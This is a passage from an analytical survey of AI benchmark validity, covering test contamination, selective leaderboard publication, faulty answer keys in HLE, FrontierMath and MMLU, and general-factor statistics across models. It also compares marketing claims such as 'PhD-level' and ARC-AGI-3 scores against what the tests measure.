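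These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers evidently found it hard to judge whether a definition was "contested". The search also stopped in 2024 and covered only conference papers, so it missed benchmarks that companies publish on their own websites.

Bean and colleagues found a weakness in nearly every article, but an article could easily fall short on at least one of their eight recommendations. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but see a problem when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

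### Faults that raise scores

Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is. The clearest evidence is a model reciting the answers, as OpenAI found when GPT-5.2 reproduced the reference fix for a SWE-bench Verified task. A subtler method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether scores fall, as Bean and colleagues note they did for GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported drops of up to eight points on a fresh set of problems, which showed that contamination had inflated some scores. But many of the strongest models hardly dropped, so contamination didn't explain the best scores.

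Even a small leak of test questions into training data can change which of two close models scores higher. Suppose the invented Model A answers 180 of 200 science questions correctly and a rival answers 176. Suppose also that 20 of the questions had leaked into Model A's training data, and that it answered all 20 correctly but would have managed only 14 without the leak. Without the leak, Model A would have scored 174, or 87%, and the rival would have been ahead.

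A model can also be fitted to a benchmark whose questions it has never seen. Bean and colleagues point out that the many researchers who work on a popular benchmark keep whatever techniques raise the score, and over the years those techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular. Developers can speed this up by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test, which *The Benchmark Trap* says is widely assumed to have happened with SWE-bench. Searching the training data for exact copies of the questions won't detect either practice.

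Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two unnamed models, has no answer key to leak, but it was vulnerable to selective publication. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few large companies could test several private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release.

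Picking the best of many results raises a score even if every version is equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions of a model each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Under the Elo formula, that version would appear likely to win 53% of comparisons with a model that is actually its equal. This advantage is small in any one conversation, but it is enough to change a model's rank when many models have similar ratings. New votes will gradually correct the rating once the model is public.

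Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. A company with more data can learn more about what voters like. When the team trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test roughly doubled.

The platform disputed much of this. It replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted, and that companies that chose to submit fewer weren't treated unfairly. It objected to simulations like the one above because real versions differ, so the best of them may have won on merit. It also noted that the related test used an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, not human votes. These are reasonable points about the size of the effect, but they don't remove it, because a reader who sees one published rating can't tell whether it was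 the only attempt or the best of 27. Some of the team worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but that doesn't change the argument about picking the best result.

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in the Arena that was tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower. The platform said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

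### Faults that lower scores

Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect, because a model loses the mark when it answers correctly. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the test that HLE-Diamond is derived from.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because leading models had scored above 90% on older tests, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries competed for a $500,000 prize pool and produced 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The organisers first tested each question on leading AI models and rejected any that the models could answer. Experts then reviewed the rest in two rounds.

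This filter made the test harder, but it also raised the share of questions with wrong official answers. In a made-up example, experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and models can solve 90% of the other 950. The filter removes 855 sound questions and leaves 95. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions stay in, because the models' answers don't match the wrong official ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about a third. Any test that keeps only the questions that models are marked as getting wrong will have this problem unless someone checks the answers thoroughly afterwards.

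The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer in full. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading. If that is right, even someone who knew every correct answer would have scored not much above 70% in those subjects. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the HLE team partly replicated the finding and then launched an updated version, HLE-Rolling.

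Another group reviewed the whole exam, revised and certified 1,143 questions, and set aside 689 whose answers they couldn't settle. Eight leading models scored seven to ten points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong.

Scale AI announced at the launch that models had answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, and presented the exam as a test of whether AI had reached "world-class expert-level reasoning". But the organisers had removed questions that models could answer, and an unknown share of the rest had faulty answer keys. The low scores therefore don't establish that AI was far from expert level, or show how often models would have failed on expert questions in general.

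HLE-Diamond is the repaired version. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as 1,000 questions that the HLE team cleaned and refined with help from research communities. In August 2026, the highest score Artificial Analysis listed for the old exam was 55.5%, and in October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the new one. The difference does not measure progress, because the scores come from different models and different sets of questions. The old figure covers 2,158 text-only questions, while HLE-Diamond includes 272 with images.

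Very hard tests are difficult to check because few people can solve the problems. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, but allowed for 10% to be cautious in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Models had solved 57% of the problems by then, and Epoch concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Since a model will seldom match a wrong answer key, a large part of the 43% unsolved at the time of the earlier estimate may have been unsolved only because the problems were faulty.

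Errors also turn up in old and heavily used tests. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers school and university subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the 69 disputed questions had a wrong official answer, and that the answer the models shared was correct for 61. That makes at least 1.2% of the questions faulty. This error rate could account for much of the gap between two models near the top, though it hardly matters for a model that scores 60%.

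Wrong answer keys can even raise the score of a model that has memorised them. If a model repeatedly gives the official answer to questions where that answer is wrong, it has probably seen the test. Faulty questions can therefore help detect contamination once someone has identified them.

Marking errors can raise or lower a score. Researchers had two AI judges mark the same answers from five models to a set of competition mathematics problems, and the judges gave different scores and ranked the models differently. Humans checked the clean questions on which the judges disagreed and found that the judge built for that benchmark was wrong in 96.4% of those cases.

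### When companies' own scores hold up

Companies might exaggerate their scores when they test their own models. Epoch AI compared the scores that eight developers had reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with the results of its own runs.

| Model | Score the company gave | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
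| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the companies' figures and Epoch's was statistically significant. Six of the eight companies' figures were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference was only 0.7 points. (Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used an outside tester's figure that the company had endorsed.) The figure for Llama 4 Maverick, whose Arena entry had caused trouble, was within three points of Epoch's. The standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the comparison would have missed a three-point exaggeration in any single case, though it would probably have detected a ten-point one.

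The comparison covers one model per company on one benchmark, GPQA, a multiple-choice test that leaves little room for differences in setup. FrontierMath leaves much more. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, compares two results for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high effort setting. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% with its own setup. Both figures may be honest. OpenAI knew how to get good work out of its model, and a customer with an ordinary setup might have got something closer to Epoch's result. A benchmark score can understate what a model is able to do if the setup is weak, and can just as easily overstate what most users will see if the setup is strong.

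An independent run also doesn't show whether the questions had leaked. A model that has memorised the answers to GPQA will score equally well whether Epoch or the company that made the model runs the test.

### Whether better tests would be enough

*The Benchmark Trap*, by Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft, goes further than the audits, arguing that the systematic lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless" and that repairing individual tests would not fix the main problem. A high score brings a company customers, citations and trust, so researchers direct their work towards whatever the popular tests measure. Well-funded institutions increasingly create those tests, so the companies that build AI systems have a lot of influence over how others judge those systems, while users have almost none. Branford and Kraft call this a structural injustice, the philosopher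 Iris Marion Young's term for harm that arises when many people follow normal and often well-meant practices.

Branford and Kraft's main example is again FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation, and Epoch AI and OpenAI kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking FrontierMath score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft present no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders had no way to check.

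"Largely useless" is too strong for the evidence they cite. They rely on Bean and colleagues, who counted how many articles offered evidence of validity, not how many tests turned out to be invalid. And a faulty test can still put models in the right order. If a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong and no model ever matches a wrong key, a model that deserves a score of *t* will get

(1 − *e*) × *t*,

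provided the faulty questions are no harder than the rest. With 20% of the keys wrong, models that deserve 80% and 70% get 64% and 56%. Both look worse than they are, and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better model still wins. The order changes only if the fault affects the models differently. If the weaker model had memorised the official answers to half of the faulty questions, it would gain ten points and finish ahead, by 66% to 64%.

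Contamination and selective publication damage rankings more than wrong answer keys do, because they favour particular models. Testers can reduce contamination by keeping questions private and replacing them often, and can reduce selective publication by requiring companies to disclose how many versions they tried. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and guessing, it removed the 600 questions it had published and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. But outsiders can't check the answers to private tests, so errors can go uncorrected for a long time, as they did in FrontierMath, which was mostly unpublished.

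Still, none of these repairs makes a test measure the ability it is named after. A private test with a perfect answer key could rank ten models correctly on encyclopedia passages without showing how they handle a sarcastic email. Branford and Kraft are more convincing on this point. They want evaluators to treat every test as limited to a particular place and use, and to involve the people whom the results affect. They also admit that benchmarks persist partly because nobody has yet found a better alternative. The insurance company that tests models on its own claims files already does a small part of what they ask for. Someone choosing a chatbot at home could do the same with a dozen questions from their own work, though with so few questions, only a large difference between two models would be informative.

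## Statistical studies of whether one general ability lies behind the scores

Faults in a single test matter less when many different tests rank models similarly. A wrong answer key in a physics exam can't raise a model's score on a contract law test, so a model that does best in physics, law and coding probably has some advantage that helps in all three. This is the best statistical case for calling one model "smarter overall" than another.

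In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The statistical form of his idea is a *general factor*, one dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. AI scores show this pattern at least as strongly as human scores do, but perhaps for different reasons.

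### Five invented models and three tests

A small table is enough to show how researchers look for a general factor. The models and scores are invented.

| Model | Science | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 70 | 90 | 83 |
| Beech | 80 | 80 | 70 | 77 |
| Cedar | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Fir | 50 | 50 | 60 | 53 |
| Elm | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 70 | |

A correlation measures how closely two columns go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For science and coding, it is calculated by multiplying each model's distance from the science average by its distance from the coding average, then adding the products. Ash is 20 points above average in science and 10 above in coding, so its product is 20 × 10 = 200. Beech, Fir and Elm also give 200 each, and Cedar gives 0, for a total of 800. Two columns that matched perfectly would have given 1,000, so the correlation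 is 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8. Science and law also have a correlation of 0.8, and coding and law 0.7.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, using models' ranks instead of their raw scores. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small difference makes it harder to claim that a benchmark measures a specific ability, because a mathematics test that correlates with coding tests nearly as strongly as with other mathematics tests has weak discriminant validity.

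*Principal component analysis* looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variance, the standard measure of how far scores spread out. In the invented table, this first component weights the three tests almost equally, so it is close to a plain average, and it explains 85% of the variance. The second component is roughly the coding score minus the law score. It explains 10% and mainly sets Beech, the best coder, apart from the others. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains a share of

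(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

A large first component is therefore another way of describing high correlations, and doesn't add evidence of its own.

A *latent factor model* goes a step further and treats the scores as signs of something nobody can observe directly:

score = loading × factor + remainder.

In factor analysis, a test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the shared factor. The remainder covers whatever is peculiar to that test, such as an odd answer format or mislabelled questions. Principal component analysis has no such remainder, so these peculiarities can end up in the components.

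Either method can be used to predict scores. A new model that scores 90 in science is 20 points above average, so the best guess for its coding score is 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76. The same rule predicts a coding score of 68 for Beech, but Beech scored 80. Someone who picked a coding model by its general score would choose Ash, even though Beech is better at coding.

### What the studies found

Ryan Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes three early attempts to apply these methods to language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which they had expected because they had data on only 29 AI models.

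Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They tried to sort the tests into separate abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. One general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge fit better. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that they still preferred to speak of "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the results resembled acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning.

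Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced scores on seven benchmarks to three components and used weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training compute.

Later studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results that Artificial Analysis had collected, and all ten of its benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on that factor.

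| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |

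For comparison, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores on mental tests. This comparison does not show that AI models have more general intelligence than people, because the percentages depend on which tests and models a study includes, and some studies count only the variance that tests share.

The range of models tested affects the result most. The invented table includes two models, Fir and Elm, that are below average at everything. Without them, the correlation between science and coding falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the correlation between coding and law falls from 0.7 to −0.5. Among the top three models, those that score higher on coding tend to score lower on law. A dominant factor across all five models therefore doesn't help a customer choose among them.

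Epoch AI warns of the same effect in real data. Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, so studies that mix old and new models get high correlations. Krakauer's results may show what happens in a narrower range. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models specialised for reasoning. However, the later group has only four models, so three components always account for all its variance, and the first would explain at least a third even if the scores were random.

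### Whether the general factor is just model size

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models usually do better on nearly everything, so a general factor might reflect only size. Kearns tested this with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face ran thousands of open models through the same tests. He used 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning puzzles. In one, the model must detect sarcasm, and in another it must name the shape that a piece of drawing code produces.

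The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. Model size accounted for only 47% of the variation in this factor, too little to support Kearns's conclusion that the factor is an illusory stand-in for size. When he removed the effect of size from every subtask, the average correlation fell only to 0.48. Models of the same size still tended to be good or bad at many subtasks at once, perhaps because some had better training data.

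His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, works in two steps. Size influences several hidden capabilities, and those capabilities then influence the scores, with room for error at each subtask. It also replaces the straight line between capability and score with an *item response curve*, which psychologists use to describe how the chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty:

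*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>).

Here *θ* is ability, *b* is difficulty, *c* is the chance of guessing correctly and *a* controls how steeply the curve rises. For a question with four options, *c* is 0.25. With *a* set to 1, someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises that to 80%. But going from three to four units above the difficulty adds only about two percentage points, because the curve flattens near 100%. Kearns applies the curve to a whole subtask by assuming that its questions are equally hard.

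With the curve and the size data, Kearns found three sizeable factors instead of a single dominant one. They explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first is strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on keeping track of several steps. The dominant factor split because he changed the shape of the curve, since using the curve without the size data gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns, however, takes the split as evidence that adding size showed the general factor to be an illusion.

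Kearns also compared how well three methods predict scores on unfamiliar tasks. He hid one subtask at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to predict the highest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Ruan and colleagues' components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

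The errors are on a transformed scale, not in percentage points. The structured model did better than Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of the gap between their averages comes from one subtask. The clearer result is that size alone predicted the scores badly. If the scores reflected little except size, knowing a model's size would have been nearly as useful as knowing its other scores.

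All this evidence comes from open models on multiple-choice puzzles. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025 because its tests no longer measured what newer models could do. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis on those models.

### Putting old and new models on one scale

Item response curves also help compare models that have hardly any useful tests in common. The best models of 2020 and 2026 are an example, because the old tests are too easy for the new models and the new tests are too hard for the old ones. A *linked scale* connects such models through tests of intermediate difficulty.

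Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while a new model scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. With no guessing and the same standard slope for all three curves, a score of 50% means a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, and 88% means it is two units higher. If the medium test is at 0, the old model is at 0, the new model and the hard test are at 2, and the easy test is at −2. The old model should then get about 12% on the hard test and the new one about 98% on the easy test, although nobody has measured either result.

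The comparison depends entirely on the medium test. If that test's questions had leaked to the new model, and it would otherwise have scored 73%, the model should be placed at 1 instead of 2, and the hard test should move down by the same amount. Real scales use many overlapping tests, so one flawed test distorts them less.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer program adjusted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the curves matched the scores as closely as possible. It used no hand-chosen weights and no release dates. The team accepts that one number can't fully describe a model, but wanted to see how well the simplest version would work.

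The method became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. That value can shift slightly even if the model's results don't change, because new data changes the estimates of how hard the benchmarks are. Epoch also calculates separate values for some subjects, so a model might have 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

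Artificial Analysis launched a similar scale, the Progress Index, in October 2026. Unlike the fixed-weight Intelligence Index, it tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response estimate of general capability across the company's tests, and uses it to chart progress by country and the falling price of a given level of capability. The progress charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, so they are a better guide to a model's best performance than to what a customer will get on a cheaper setting.

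### How well a general score predicts other results

If models have a general ability, their scores on some tests should help predict their scores on tests they haven't taken. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), the largest recent check, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores. Two factors worked better than one or three, and they explained more than 90% of the variance in the parts of the score table with no gaps.

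They also tested how well someone reading about a new release could predict its scores. For each of 27 models, they used only data from before its launch and five of its own scores. The median error rose only slightly, to 4.8 points. Predictions this accurate can distinguish a strong model from a mediocre one, and a company could use them to decide which tests are worth paying for. They can't reliably rank the leading models, because half of the errors are larger than 4.8 points and those models' scores often differ by less than that. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, since the results may show where a model fails.

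But these are predictions of benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. If developers train their models for popular benchmarks in general, the predictions could be accurate even if the scores are of little use for judging how well a model would do someone's work. The case for human *g* is stronger in this respect because, as Krakauer notes, *g* also predicts job performance and educational attainment.

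Ho and colleagues came closer to practical work by comparing their capability estimates with time horizons from the research group METR, which measure how long people need for the tasks, mainly in software, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Among models kept out of the fitting, the estimates explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while one science benchmark, GPQA Diamond, explained 75%. The combined scale therefore added something, although the comparison covered only about two dozen models. The estimates and time horizons also both rise with release date, which would produce a high correlation even if neither were much help in choosing between two models from the same month. A stricter test would check whether, among several models released together, those with higher general scores make fewer mistakes in, say, an insurance company's claims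 files.

### Other explanations for a common factor

Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a real capacity that causes people to do well on many tests. Psychologists still argue about whether that capacity exists. A common factor can also arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills, or when skills help each other develop.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises a further possibility for AI models by imagining two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on each one because customers want them all. A company might buy legal documents, hire programmers to write coding exercises and pay scientists to set problems. Its next model would improve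 in law, coding and science together, and the table of scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

The difference matters for tasks that nobody has trained models to do. In the deep world, a model with a high general score should also do well on an unusual task, such as working out the rules of a village card game from a video, but there is much less reason to expect this in the contingent world. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general factor. However, outsiders can't see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to know what counts as unusual for that model.

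Epoch found some evidence for the contingent world. In its data, the first component explained only about half of the variance. Models scored high on a much smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance, if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw a similar split. Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different strengths. Still, two models with the same general score can differ a good deal in what they are good at.

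A general factor can also fail to reflect weaknesses that all models share, because it describes only the differences between them. If Ash, Beech, Cedar, Fir and Elm all scored 5% at counting objects in photographs, their scores would have no variance, so adding the counting test would not change the general factor. Ash would still rank as the best model overall, even though a child could count the objects more accurately.

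The size of a gap on a linked scale is also open to doubt. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that such intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions. He compares them with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A different curve could keep the AI models in the same order but change the distances between them.

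Epoch says that equal steps on its index don't correspond to equal steps in everything else people care about. When it launched the index, a five-point gain went with a rough doubling of METR's time horizon. If that held throughout, and a model at 130 could handle one-hour tasks, a model at 140 could handle four-hour tasks and one at 150 could handle 16-hour tasks. The second ten-point gain would add four times as many hours as the first. A journalist could use the same three models to report steady progress or rapid acceleration. It would also be wrong to call the model at 150 "15% smarter" than the one at 130, because Epoch chose both numbers for convenience and the scale has no true zero.

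## Public claims on record, from "PhD-level" to "the AGI era"

When companies describe a model to the public, they compare it to someone with a PhD or suggest that it may be the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rarely report a score, such as 150 on a linked scale. OpenAI has made both claims. People associate the PhD comparison with a benchmark called GPQA and the AGI claim with one called ARC-AGI-3, and the public record shows how the wording changed between the test and the slogan.

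### GPQA's questions and the people who answered them

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) introduced GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that an intelligent outsider couldn't answer by searching the web. Specialists who had or were pursuing PhDs wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, and so did skilled people from different fields, who could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders got 34%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

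That is a low score for people working in their own field. It rises to 74% after excluding clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards, and faulty questions may explain some of the remaining wrong answers.

The outsiders' score of 34% is more relevant to the phrase "PhD-level". They were highly educated, but in other subjects. A physicist with a doctorate, for example, counts as an outsider on an organic chemistry question. A PhD in one science evidently helps little with hard questions in another, so "PhD-level" doesn't mean much without a named subject.

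Rein and colleagues wanted to study how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, so they needed questions with answers that specialists know and other people can't easily check. They weren't trying to certify models as scientists.

### From a science score to "an expert in anything"

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The announcement used GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions that specialists mostly answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. The questions were chosen partly because the original specialists got them right, which would have inflated those specialists' scores on the subset. OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs, who scored 69.7%. The model scored about 78%, or roughly 16 more correct answers.

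The wording changed in stages.

| Date | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | "Graduate-level", in GPQA's title | The questions |
| June 2024 | "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks", from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief | Models she expected within a couple of years |
| September 2024 | "PhD-level science questions", in the o1 announcement | The questions |
| September 2024 | "Exceeds human PhD-level accuracy", in the same announcement | o1's score on one benchmark |
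| August 2025 | "A legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | GPT-5, on every subject |

OpenAI summarized the evidence fairly when it announced o1. It wrote that the results "do not imply that o1 is more capable than a PhD in all respects", only that the model was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. Eleven months later, Altman dropped both limits, claiming expertise in every subject rather than better performance on some problems in three sciences.

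GPQA was only part of the basis for Altman's line. Murati had used the PhD comparison three months before OpenAI published o1's score, as the next step after a toddler and a bright high-school student. Altman used a similar progression to describe how it feels to talk to the models, which no benchmark measures. He said GPT-3 felt like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student.

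OpenAI had other evidence for GPT-5. Its launch page reported 88.4% on GPQA for the Pro version, and 94.6% on a school mathematics competition and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5. It also described an internal test of work from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and sales, in which GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases. This test comes closest to supporting "anything", but experts did better in the other half. The GPQA score supports the slogan for difficult science questions with four possible answers, and the other results extend that support to some mathematics, programming and office work, but no test covered "anything".

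### GPT-5's launch week

Users soon found GPT-5 making mistakes that no one expects from a person with a PhD. It told some of them that "blueberry" contains three b's, and it invented state names when asked for a labelled map of the United States. These examples spread widely because they seemed to refute the slogan.

These errors refute "in anything" if it is taken literally, but they are weaker evidence about GPT-5's ability in science. Language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, which makes them oddly weak at spelling, and lettering on a map depends on image generation as well as geography. ChatGPT also switched automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Altman said the switch had failed for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some users who expected the model with the high GPQA score were probably talking to the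 fast model.

A reader who relied on the human comparison would still have been misled. A person with a doctorate in chemistry can almost certainly count the letters in a word, so the word "PhD" implied that the model could too, although its GPQA score did not guarantee this.

GPQA can no longer separate leading models. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Astra scores 96.0% on the Diamond subset and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%. Research results are now better evidence of research ability. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. A mathematician could earn a doctorate with a result like that, so it supports calling Astra "PhD-level" in number theory much better than a multiple-choice score could.

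### How ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with people

The second claim involves a very different kind of test, a set of 135 small puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games therefore avoid language and specialist knowledge, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs.

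If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model's credit for that level is

(*h* / *a*)².

With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. Later levels carry more weight. A model can get up to 115% on a level it completes very efficiently, which can make up for a slightly poor score on another level but not for levels it never finishes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

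The foundation set the baseline by testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they were paid about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and saw each game only once. At first, the baseline was the second-best player's result on each level. The foundation later switched to the median player's result, because one lucky run could make the old baseline unreasonably hard to match.

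That median covers only the people who completed the level, so on hard levels the baseline describes the more successful players. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people out of a panel of about ten solved each game. But on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%.

### Two setups, 62.7% and 99.9%

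ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 semi-private games, which it hides from the public and uses to test companies' models. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports separate results for each of the two test setups.

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The other setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the adapter compresses the older parts, a process called compaction.

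| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run without it, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to redo it.

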